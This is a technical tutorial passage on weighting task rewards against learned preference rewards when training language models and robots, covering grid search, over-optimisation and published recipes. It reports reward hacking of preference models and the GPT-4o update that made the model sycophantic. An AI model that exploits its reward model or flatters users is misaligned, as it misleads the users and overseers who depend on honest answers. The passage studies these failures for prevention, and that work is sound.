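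Two more recent recipes rely less on the KL penalty and the pretraining loss. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) set the KL coefficient to 0.001 when they trained a model to reason, and they replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. The penalty then limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually move from its starting point. The training objective in *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, has neither a KL term nor a pretraining loss. Both recipes train on large numbers of problems with checkable answers, which directly protects the skills needed to solve them.

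### Adding both scores to each answer

When a verifier supplies the task reward, the simplest way to include preferences is to add the reward model's score to the verifier's reward for every answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open family of language models, compared this sum with the verifier's reward alone. The verifier gave 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers used prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and repeated the comparison at six KL penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1.

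The verifier's reward alone did better on GSM8K. Adding the reward model's scores also made the average over all the tests noisier. The researchers advised against using those scores.

This result covers one task and one weight, so it does not rule out a smaller λ or a gate. A right answer still outranks a wrong one as long as the reward model's scores for the same problem differ by less than 10. If the scores stayed within that range, the harm came from how the reward model ranked right answers against each other and wrong answers against each other, and a general reward model may be poor at judging mathematics. HERO's gated scores, described earlier, did improve accuracy, but its reward model was trained mostly on answers known to be right or wrong.

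Tulu 3 also used a general reward model to initialize PPO's critic, which predicts the reward. This gave the highest GSM8K score and higher average scores than initializing the critic from the language model. The critic affects how the model learns without changing the objective. Similarly, Knox and Stone found that human trainers' advice helped more when it guided the choice of actions than when it was added to the reward.

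The model also had little need for a preference reward at this stage, because it had already been trained on human and automatic comparisons. The KL penalty kept it close to that earlier version, which helped preserve the learned preferences while the reward trained it on the task. In the final 8-billion-parameter model, training with the verifier raised GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6%. The score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares chat answers, rose from 33.5 to 34.5, but the average safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

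Adding a preference score makes more sense when one answer has to satisfy both rewards. A program can check that a letter has three paragraphs, but a model can pass this check with three paragraphs of nonsense. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes this problem in a system built for a company's own requests. The researchers tried a stronger KL penalty, penalties on length, a penalty from a language model that graded answers from 1 to 10, and penalties based on a reward model.

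The best results came from setting a reward-model score threshold for each prompt and penalising answers that passed the check but scored below the threshold. The researchers tried basing the threshold on reference answers, the model's own earlier version, and a much larger model. The larger model gave the strongest and most consistent gains on a Russian test of instruction following.

A separate threshold for each prompt accounts for differences in the learned reward's constant. Comparisons do not fix this constant, and it can differ between prompts because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 2 may therefore be poor for one request and excellent for another. One fixed threshold would penalise good answers to some prompts and let bad answers to others pass. However, the test measured how well the model followed checkable instructions, so it does not show how much more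 people liked the answers.

### Giving each prompt one reward

Instead of adding two scores, an engineer can give each prompt the reward that suits it. Mathematics problems go to the verifier and requests for advice go to the reward model. If a share q of the prompts goes to the reward model, training maximises

(1 − q) × task reward on checkable prompts + q × preference reward on the others

This is the convex form again, with λ = q/(1 − q), but the mixture of prompts now sets the weight. No answer receives both rewards, so a pleasant tone cannot make up for a wrong result. GRPO's division is also no longer a problem for λ, because each group of answers has only one reward. The two rewards still train the same network, so progress on one kind of prompt can affect the other.

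StepFun divided the rewards in this way for STEP3-VL-10B, an image-and-text model. For problems with a known answer, another language model checked the response and could reject a correct answer if the reasoning was faulty. For open-ended prompts, a reward model compared each response with one from a stronger model. StepFun also penalized mixed languages and overconfident claims, and it set the reward to zero if a response invented a reference or link. This last rule acts as a gate inside the preference reward.

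The two kinds of training also took place at different times. The model trained for 600 iterations on checkable problems, then for 300 on open-ended prompts. Each iteration used 512 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt in the first stage and 8 in the second. That makes about 4.9 million answers for the task reward and 1.2 million for the preference reward. If the two stages had been mixed, q would have been 0.2 and λ 0.25. The preference stage probably had more influence than it would have had in a mixture with λ = 0.25, because it came later. The model then trained for another 500 iterations on checkable problems, for a mode in which it combines several attempts.

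StepFun's larger text model has the same division. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference and outputs its confidence that the answer would win. This confidence suits a combined system because it is a probability and so has a known range, unlike an ordinary preference score.

Separating the rewards may not always be necessary. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used a reward model for mathematics as well as chat. When the researchers replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts, the language model kept its mathematics scores, including 78.6% on the standard MATH-500 test. It also gained 19.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.8 on Arena-Hard, both chat tests.

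Using one reward per prompt does not encourage readable mathematics, because a correct proof that switches between English and Chinese still earns the full reward. Guo and colleagues ran into this problem and added a reward equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that belonged to the target language. They added it directly to the reward for every prompt, including those with a verifier. In a separate test it lowered performance slightly, but they kept it because people find the result easier to read. This preference reward was written by hand, but a learned one involves the same trade-off between task performance and what people prefer.

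### Over-optimisation and DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

A preference reward only estimates what people want, so training can over-optimise it, meaning that its score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted the choices of the people who had trained them 72.4% of the time and those of other people 69.6% of the time. People agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so some of these errors are ordinary disagreement, but the errors still give a model many chances to find answers that score higher than they should.

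Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If training selects answers that score 2 points above average, their quality is on average only 1 point higher, and the other point is error. In this simple case, quality rises half as fast as the score and never falls. Quality can fall when training leads to answers unlike any that people compared, because the errors there may be far larger. This seems to have happened in the run described earlier, where accuracy collapsed with HERO's reward model as the only reward.

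A KL penalty delays over-optimisation by keeping the model near familiar answers, but DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 is too small to do much of this. By the earlier formula, a reward difference of 0.01 could multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GRPO's normalisation changes the exact figure, but the penalty is still so weak that the main protection against over-optimisation is limiting the number of training steps.

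Guo and colleagues used that protection in the last stage of reinforcement learning for R1, which had 1,700 steps. They added general prompts and the preference reward models, for helpfulness and safety, only in the final 400 steps, because they found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking. Mathematics and programming problems kept their rule-based rewards during those 400 steps. The next table compares the model before and after the whole stage.

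| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1746 | 2029 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The chat scores rose steeply, and mathematics and programming improved as well. Most of the gain in chat probably came from the last 400 steps, since an earlier stage of reasoning training had raised AlpacaEval 2 by less than 6 points and lowered ArenaHard by almost 4. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the preference rewards on mathematics, because 1,300 steps of reasoning practice came first and could have hidden a small loss.

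Language models judge both chat tests, so the scores don't measure human approval. The helpfulness reward model was also trained on 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek's own V3 model had judged using a prompt format taken from ArenaHard, so some of the improvement may reflect a match between the training reward and the test.

The safe length of training depends on the reward model, the prompts and the learning rate, so four hundred steps is not a general limit. Training on a preference reward alone can leave checkable skills almost intact. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on about 7,500 chat prompts with no verifier. Across eight runs that started from a model with supervised training, chat scores rose by about 15 to 25 points. Scores on IFBench, which tests instructions that a program can check, fell in five runs and rose in three,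 by at most 3 points in each. General knowledge improved in seven of the eight runs.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a preference reward. When the Tulu 3 researchers weakened the KL penalty, models trained only on the verifier's reward moved further from their starting point, and their average score across all the tests usually fell. A mathematics verifier is hard to exploit, but it doesn't measure the model's other skills.

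### A second preference signal in GPT-4o

Adding a reward can also weaken existing ones. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, too ready to flatter users and agree with them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in its early explanation, *expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

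This can happen even if nobody lowers the weight on the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward is the only one at first, so its correlation with the total is 1. If an engineer adds an uncorrelated reward with the same spread, the correlation falls to 0.71, as in the earlier example of two normalised rewards. When the two rewards conflict, the new one can decide the outcome. They might conflict, for example, when a user is plainly wrong but would enjoy being told they are right.

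Both signals in this case concerned what people prefer, so the update is evidence that one preference signal can dilute another, not that adding one reduces performance on a task a verifier can check. OpenAI also made several changes at once, and its explanation does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

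## Choosing the weight by grid search and by other methods

An engineer can use the bound on lost task return to identify which weights are safe, but needs trained agents and fresh human judgements to find out which of those weights people would like best. The simplest method is grid search, in which the engineer trains agents at several fixed values of λ and compares them.

### The steps of a grid search

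1. Freeze the reward model and the constants that normalise the two rewards, so that λ = 0.3 means the same in every run.
2. Choose the weights. Include 0 and space the others by factors of about three, as in 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3.
3. Write down the rule for picking a weight before seeing any results.
4. Train several agents at each weight, each from a different random seed.
5. Measure task success over a fixed set of test situations. Separately, ask people to compare each weight's agents with those trained at λ = 0, without telling them which is which.
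6. Apply the rule.
7. Train new agents at the chosen weight and at 0, with fresh seeds, and measure both again.

The agents trained at λ = 0 show what the task reward achieves alone. In the human comparisons, people judge the agents trained at every other weight against the λ = 0 agents, so the approval figures are comparable across weights.

Spacing the grid by factors of three suits λ because λ multiplies a reward. An increase of 0.1 doubles the preference reward's influence when λ is 0.1 but raises it by only about 3% when λ is 2.9. In the earlier example of four policies, searching the grid above finds all three policies that a weighted sum can select: A at 0 and 0.1, B at 0.3, and C at 1 and 3. If the largest weight tried gives the best result, the engineer should extend the grid to larger weights.

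### Why the combined return cannot choose λ

Changing λ changes what the combined return measures, so the combined return that training software reports can't be used to compare weights. In the four-policy example, the highest combined return rises from 10 at λ = 0 to 15 at λ = 1 and 35 at λ = 3, so picking the weight with the highest combined return would select the largest weight in the grid.

Suppose all episodes last equally long and the engineer subtracts a constant from the preference reward at each step, lowering every preference return by 10. This leaves the best policy at each weight unchanged. But the best policy's combined return is now 10 at λ = 0 and 5 at both λ = 1 and λ = 3, so choosing the weight with the highest combined return would give λ = 0.

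A score with a fixed definition avoids the problem. Kim and colleagues scored all their robot arms with the same measure, regardless of the reward each arm had trained on.

### Three rules applied to one table

The figures in this table are invented. Approval is the share of comparisons that an agent wins against the agents trained at λ = 0, so it is 50% at λ = 0 by definition.

| λ | Task success | Human approval |
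|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 63% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 48% | 73% |

One rule is to choose the weight with the highest approval among those that keep success above a set minimum. With a minimum of 72%, that weight is λ = 0.3.

Another rule is to choose the bend in the curve, the point after which further gains in approval come with much larger losses in success. Going from λ = 0.3 to 1 raises approval by 7 points and lowers success by 5, but going from 1 to 3 raises approval by only 3 and lowers success by 22. A common way to locate the bend is to plot approval against success, draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and take the point farthest from it, which here is λ = 1. However, if the engineer had never tried λ = 3, the line would end at λ = 1 and the same calculation would give 0.3.

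A fixed utility adds the two measurements:

utility = task success + k × human approval

With k = 1, λ = 1 scores 140 and λ = 0.3 scores 138. With k = 0.5, λ = 1 scores 105 and λ = 0.3 scores 106.5. The two weights tie at k = 5/7, or about 0.71. The engineer still has to choose an exchange rate, but k is easier to discuss than λ because it is the number of points of success that one point of approval is worth.

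The floor suits an authoritative task reward, and the utility suits cases where some loss of success is acceptable and the trade-off rate is known. The bend is the weakest of the three because it depends on which weights the engineer happened to try rather than on anyone's needs. An engineer who chose the rule after seeing this table could justify a weight of either 0.3 or 1, so the rule has to be chosen first.

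### What the grid costs and how precise it is

A grid search over five weights with five seeds each takes 25 training runs. Retesting the best weight and λ = 0 on five new seeds each takes ten more. If raters spend 15 seconds on each comparison, about the pace of Ding and colleagues' raters, 500 comparisons take about two hours for each weight, and the four weights above zero take a little over eight hours in total.

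If an agent succeeds with probability p in each of n independent attempts, the standard error of its measured success rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A 75% success rate over 120 attempts has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 120), or about 4 points. The difference between two such success rates has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the 5-point gap between λ = 0.3 and λ = 1 in the invented table could easily be due to chance. With about 640 attempts at each weight, that gap would be twice its standard error.

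The same arithmetic applies to the off-road robot experiments of Nayak and colleagues, who mention 30 attempts and four test scenes. Their robots succeeded 67.5% of the time without the preference reward and 77.5% with it, which would fit 81 and 93 successes in 120 attempts. If each rate does come from 120 attempts, the 10-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

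Testing each trained agent more times does not reduce the differences that come from training. In Ding and colleagues' hand tasks, the typical spread between seeds is 27 points. Five seeds per weight would leave a standard error of 12 points, however often each hand repeats the task, and reducing it to 4 points would take about 46 seeds. Kim and colleagues report a spread of 39 points around their arm's 39% success rate, so five runs would leave a standard error of 17 points. Using the same test situations for every weight removes some of the noise, because a hard starting position then affects all the agents alike, but it does not reduce the variation between seeds.

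Human approval is easier to measure precisely. At 63% approval, 500 comparisons give a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If half the answers are "not sure", as they were for the robot hands, the 250 definite choices left give a standard error of about 3 points. Repeated comparisons of the same few agents again give little information about other seeds.

Picking the best of several noisy results also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose all five weights have a true success rate of 75%, and each is measured with a standard error of 4 points. The highest of the five measurements will average nearly 80%. Fresh seeds in the last step remove this bias if the engineer reports the new figures without averaging in the old ones.

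Noise can also change which weight the floor rule should select. At λ = 0.3, measured success is 75%, less than one standard error above the 72% floor. A cautious engineer might require success to be at least one standard error above the floor, which would mean choosing λ = 0.1 and getting 54% approval instead of 63%.

### The grids in published studies

Published grids are smaller than the one described here. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three automatic rewards, for accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning. They tried weights of 0.5, 0.334 and 0.25 on accuracy and split the rest equally between the other two. If accuracy is the task reward, the total λ is 1, 2 or 3. The table compares this grid with others from earlier sections.

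| Study | Values of λ | Reported for each value | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | Return during training | Success rates, human judgement |
| Nayak and colleagues | 0.1, 0.2 | Success, path length, clearance, approval | A matching run at λ = 0 |
| Ding and colleagues | 0.2 × average task reward, and others | Success and both rewards | Human approval |
| Liu and Chen | 0.05 to 1 at the start, then rising | Learning curves | Human approval |
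| Tao and colleagues | 0.11, 1, 9 | Accuracy | Human approval, scale of the scores |
| Lu, Wang and colleagues | 1, 2, 3 | Accuracy, length, clarity | A run at λ = 0, human approval |

Only Nayak and colleagues measured human approval at every weight they tested, and they tested only two. They list 0 to 0.5 as the range for λ but report no results above 0.2. Kim and colleagues' best weight was the largest they tried, so a higher one might do better.

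Accuracy hardly changed across the values of the weight λ that Lu, Wang and colleagues tried. In one set of experiments with GRPO, Qwen3-8B reached 83.2% at the two smaller values and 83.7% at the largest. On a test of 500 problems, the standard error at that accuracy would be 1.7 points, larger than the 0.5-point difference. The grid is too narrow to show at what weight accuracy starts to fall.

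### Whether a chosen weight carries over

A weight that works well under some training settings can work poorly under others, even if the model and the rewards stay the same. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B at λ = 1 with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, in two sets of experiments. Answers averaged 837 tokens with 78.9% accuracy in the first set, and 1,375 tokens with 76.4% accuracy in the second. The second set used a falling learning rate and no limit on the size of updates, which probably explains most of the difference.

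The right weight also depends on the model. Qwen3-8B's answers could become shorter without losing accuracy. When the same researchers trained Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with identical objectives, shorter answers consistently came with lower accuracy. A weight that seemed harmless on Qwen3-8B would therefore have reduced accuracy on the other two, although all three models are about the same size. InstructGPT's pretraining coefficient did work across model sizes, but those models came from one family and were trained on the same data.

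Each new reward model needs a new grid search, even after normalisation. When Nayak and colleagues doubled λ, approval rose with one reward model and fell with another fitted to the same choices. Kim and colleagues suggest that the best weight also depends on the task's difficulty and how reliably their network reads brain signals. The network's accuracy was about 70% to 90% for most people, so the best weight for one person may not suit another.

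An engineer can still center a new grid on an old weight. Testing four weights (0, a third of the old weight, the old weight itself, and three times the old weight) should show whether the old weight is still a good choice.

### Searching with fewer training runs

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide which weight to try next. It fits a statistical model that predicts success and approval at untried weights and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. With a success floor, one way to score a candidate weight is

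score = probability of meeting the floor × expected gain in approval

Suppose the floor is 72%. At λ = 0.5 the model predicts 74% success, give or take 3 points, and a 3-point gain in approval. At λ = 1 it predicts 68%, give or take 4, and a 6-point gain. The chances of meeting the floor are about 0.75 and 0.16. Multiplying each by the predicted gain gives scores of about 2.2 and 1.0, so the engineer trains at 0.5 next. With a single λ, this method may save only one or two training runs out of five, and the runs must be done one after another, not in parallel. It saves far more when there are several preference rewards, since five values for each of four weights make 625 combinations, too many to train in full.

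Population-based training searches for the weight λ during a single round of training. The engineer starts perhaps 20 agents with different values of λ. At intervals, the worst agents copy the network parameters and λ of the best, then multiply λ by a factor such as 0.8 or 1.2. Good values spread through the population, and no agent spends its whole training on a bad one.

The agents must be ranked by a measure that does not depend on λ. If that measure includes fresh human approval, evaluating 20 agents at ten checkpoints would take about 400 hours of comparisons, at two hours per agent at each checkpoint. The engineer would probably use the preference score instead and risk selecting agents that exploit the reward model. The method also favours weights that help soon over those that help later. The winning agent trained under a sequence of weights, so its final λ may not work from the start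 of a new run.

### Inferring weights from people's choices

People's choices between whole runs can also reveal how much they value each reward. If two runs differ by ΔT in task return and ΔP in preference return, the engineer can fit

P(first run preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ΔT + b × ΔP)))

and set λ = b/a. Suppose 73% of people choose a run that is 2 units better on the task and equal on preference. The exponent is then −1, so a = 0.5. If 73% also choose a run that is 1 unit worse on the task but 4 better on preference, then −0.5 + 4b = 1, so b = 0.375 and λ = 0.75. The people must know how each run ended and judge it as a whole, because raters who look only at style reveal nothing about a.

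*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) applies the same principle to features of behaviour that the engineer supplies in advance. The robot first estimates the weights from demonstrations, then picks comparisons that refine the estimate with as little human input as possible.

Hwang and colleagues measured how accurately such methods recover weights. Their Promptable Behaviors system has five hand-written rewards for a robot that searches a house for an object: time, path length, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety. People expressed what they wanted in five scenarios, and the researchers compared the inferred weights with weights set by experts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and 0 when they share no objective. The win rate is how often people who were given a scenario preferred the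 run made for it to a run made for another scenario, so chance is 50%.

| Human input | Amount | Cosine similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| Comparisons of single runs | 50 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| Comparisons of single runs | 500 | 0.897 | Not given |
| Comparisons of groups of two | 25 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Comparisons of groups of five | 10 | 0.862 | 58.8% |
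| Written instruction, read by ChatGPT | 1 | 0.614 | 60.0% |

In a group comparison, all the runs in a group come from the same weights, which makes the difference between the groups easier to see. Each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights. Fifty comparisons between single runs, 25 between pairs and ten between groups of five all involve 100 runs, so comparing groups improved accuracy without giving people more runs to watch.

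The weights fitted to 50 single comparisons scored worse than equal weights would have. With five objectives, equal weights always score at least 1/√5, or 0.447, against any set of non-negative weights. Hwang and colleagues' measure of concentration suggests that the fit put all the weight on one objective. This could happen if the runs differed little in reward, because the log-likelihood would then be almost linear in the weights and peak at an extreme.

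Even at a similarity of 0.935, people preferred the intended run only 65% of the time. Two clearly different sets of weights can still produce much the same path through a house. Hwang and colleagues also left success out of the preferences because they assumed everyone wants the robot to find the object. Their results show how well people's choices can set the weights between different ways of doing a task, but not how well those choices could set the weight between these preferences and the task itself.

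### Training once for many weights

A policy can take the reward weights as an input, so that its behaviour can be changed without more training. Hwang and colleagues drew a new set of weights at random for each episode, gave it to the policy along with the camera image, and rewarded the policy according to those weights. To apply this to a single λ, an engineer would draw λ between, say, 0.03 and 3 in each episode. The engineer would then train only one policy per seed for the whole grid and evaluate it at every weight.

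This matters when training takes a lot of compute. Hwang and colleagues' policy trained for 130 million steps on eight GPUs, and 25 such runs would take 3.25 billion steps. But one policy for all weights has more to learn, and may need longer training than a policy for one weight.

The conditioned policy found its object in 60% of attempts with equal weights, 68% when exploring the house had four times the weight of the other objectives, and 50% when safety had four times the weight. With 100 test attempts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points. Separate policies trained for one priority each were less dependable, and the one for exploring the house succeeded in only 20% of attempts. An ordinary policy with fixed rewards reached 61.1%, but that figure and its average episode length of 105.389 steps are both consistent with a test of only 18 attempts, so it is a poor baseline.

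Rewarded soups, a 2023 method for which Lu, Wang and colleagues cite Ramé and others, mixes models after training. The engineer fine-tunes one copy of a model on the task reward and another on the preference reward, then averages their parameters:

mixed parameters = (1 − m) × task copy + m × preference copy

Two training runs give a range of models, and trying another m requires only another evaluation. A model with m = 0.5 does not necessarily behave like one trained at λ = 1, because the share m is not a preference weight.

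Averaging works best when both copies start from the same pretrained model and stay fairly close to it. Otherwise the average can be worse than either copy. With a simple linear steering rule, averaging the parameters averages the steering commands, so if one copy passes a pedestrian on the left and the other on the right, the average drives straight toward the pedestrian. The copy trained on the preference reward alone may also forget the task, as the robot hands did. It is safer to train one copy at λ = 0 and the other at a moderate λ, then mix the two.

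### Weights that the training process adjusts

Lu, Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights waste effort because they keep pushing a model on objectives it mastered early. They also argue that a fixed weighted sum misses parts of the Pareto front. This second argument is weaker, given the earlier proof about policies that can choose at random, though a network of limited size with limited training may still fall short of the proven result.

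Their first method keeps the engineer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV)

ΔHV is the increase in hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the best checkpoints so far match or beat. The multiplier is 0.5 when a checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. It changes how strongly the model learns but doesn't change λ. As with HERO's problem weights, GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation would cancel the multiplier. Unless the researchers left out that division, the method's gains with GRPO, such as a rise in accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% in one setting, are probably noise.

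The second method does change the weights. It multiplies each weight by exp(η × I / μ), where η is a learning rate and μ limits the size of the change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. I is the dot product of that reward's gradient with the sum of all the gradients. With one task reward and one preference reward, the part that measures how they affect each other is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

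new λ = old λ × exp(η × (|∇P|² − |∇T|²) / μ)

The preference weight λ therefore rises whenever the preference gradient is longer than the task gradient. In the earlier example of a robot that has already become fast, the task gradient is (0.5, −1) and the preference gradient is (1, 2). Their squared lengths are 1.25 and 5, so λ rises, even though pleasing people now slows the robot down. The outer loop described earlier would lower λ in this case. Multiplying the reward model's output by 10 would make |∇P|² a hundred times larger, so this method is especially sensitive to the arbitrary scale of a learned reward.

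In the experiments, the weight on short answers settled at about 0.2, and most of the reduction went to the weight on accuracy. The table compares the method with the three fixed weightings on Qwen3-8B. The values are averages over each run's Pareto-optimal checkpoints.

| Algorithm | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, adjusted | Tokens, fixed | Tokens, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.0–83.6% | 83.6% | 831–861 | 650 |
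| REINFORCE | 75.5–76.4% | 80.2% | 1,336–1,375 | 1,202 |
| RLOO | 81.5–83.0% | 82.0% | 824–1,100 | 701 |

Answers became shorter with all three algorithms, and accuracy clearly improved with one. But no fixed run used the weights the method settled on, so the benefit may come from those values rather than from changing them during training. A fixed weighting also did as well under the other training settings, where GRPO at λ = 3 reached 83.7% accuracy with 650 tokens. The researchers report limited gains on the two models for which short answers and accuracy conflict, which is when an engineer most needs help choosing the weight.

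Computing a separate gradient for each reward takes a lot of computation, so Lu, Wang and colleagues used only the middle layers of the network. *SAW* (2026) avoids the extra computation by making each weight proportional to its reward's share of the total CV. CV normally stands for the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose the preference reward has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its CV is 0.4. When the model gets 20% of answers right, the task reward's CV is 2, so λ is 0.2. At 90% right, the task reward's CV is 0.33 and λ is 1.2. The weight therefore shifts toward the preference reward as the model gets better at the task. But adding 0.5 to every output of the reward model would halve its CV, and therefore λ, without changing how it ranks responses, so an engineer would need to fix the zero point of an ordinary preference reward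 before using this rule.

*OHP-RL* adjusts the weight by situation. When a person takes over the robot arm, the system compares the estimated task return of the person's action with that of the action the policy would now take. The weight's target is the logistic function of the difference, which is 0.5 if the two are equal and 0.62 if the person's action is better by 0.5. Where nobody has stepped in, training pushes the weight towards zero. This lets human guidance fade wherever the robot has caught up, but because the comparison uses task return, a correction that only makes the movement more pleasant gets no extra weight. The engineer still has to choose an overall coefficient for the preference term, though the researchers expect results to depend less on it than on an ordinary fixed weight.
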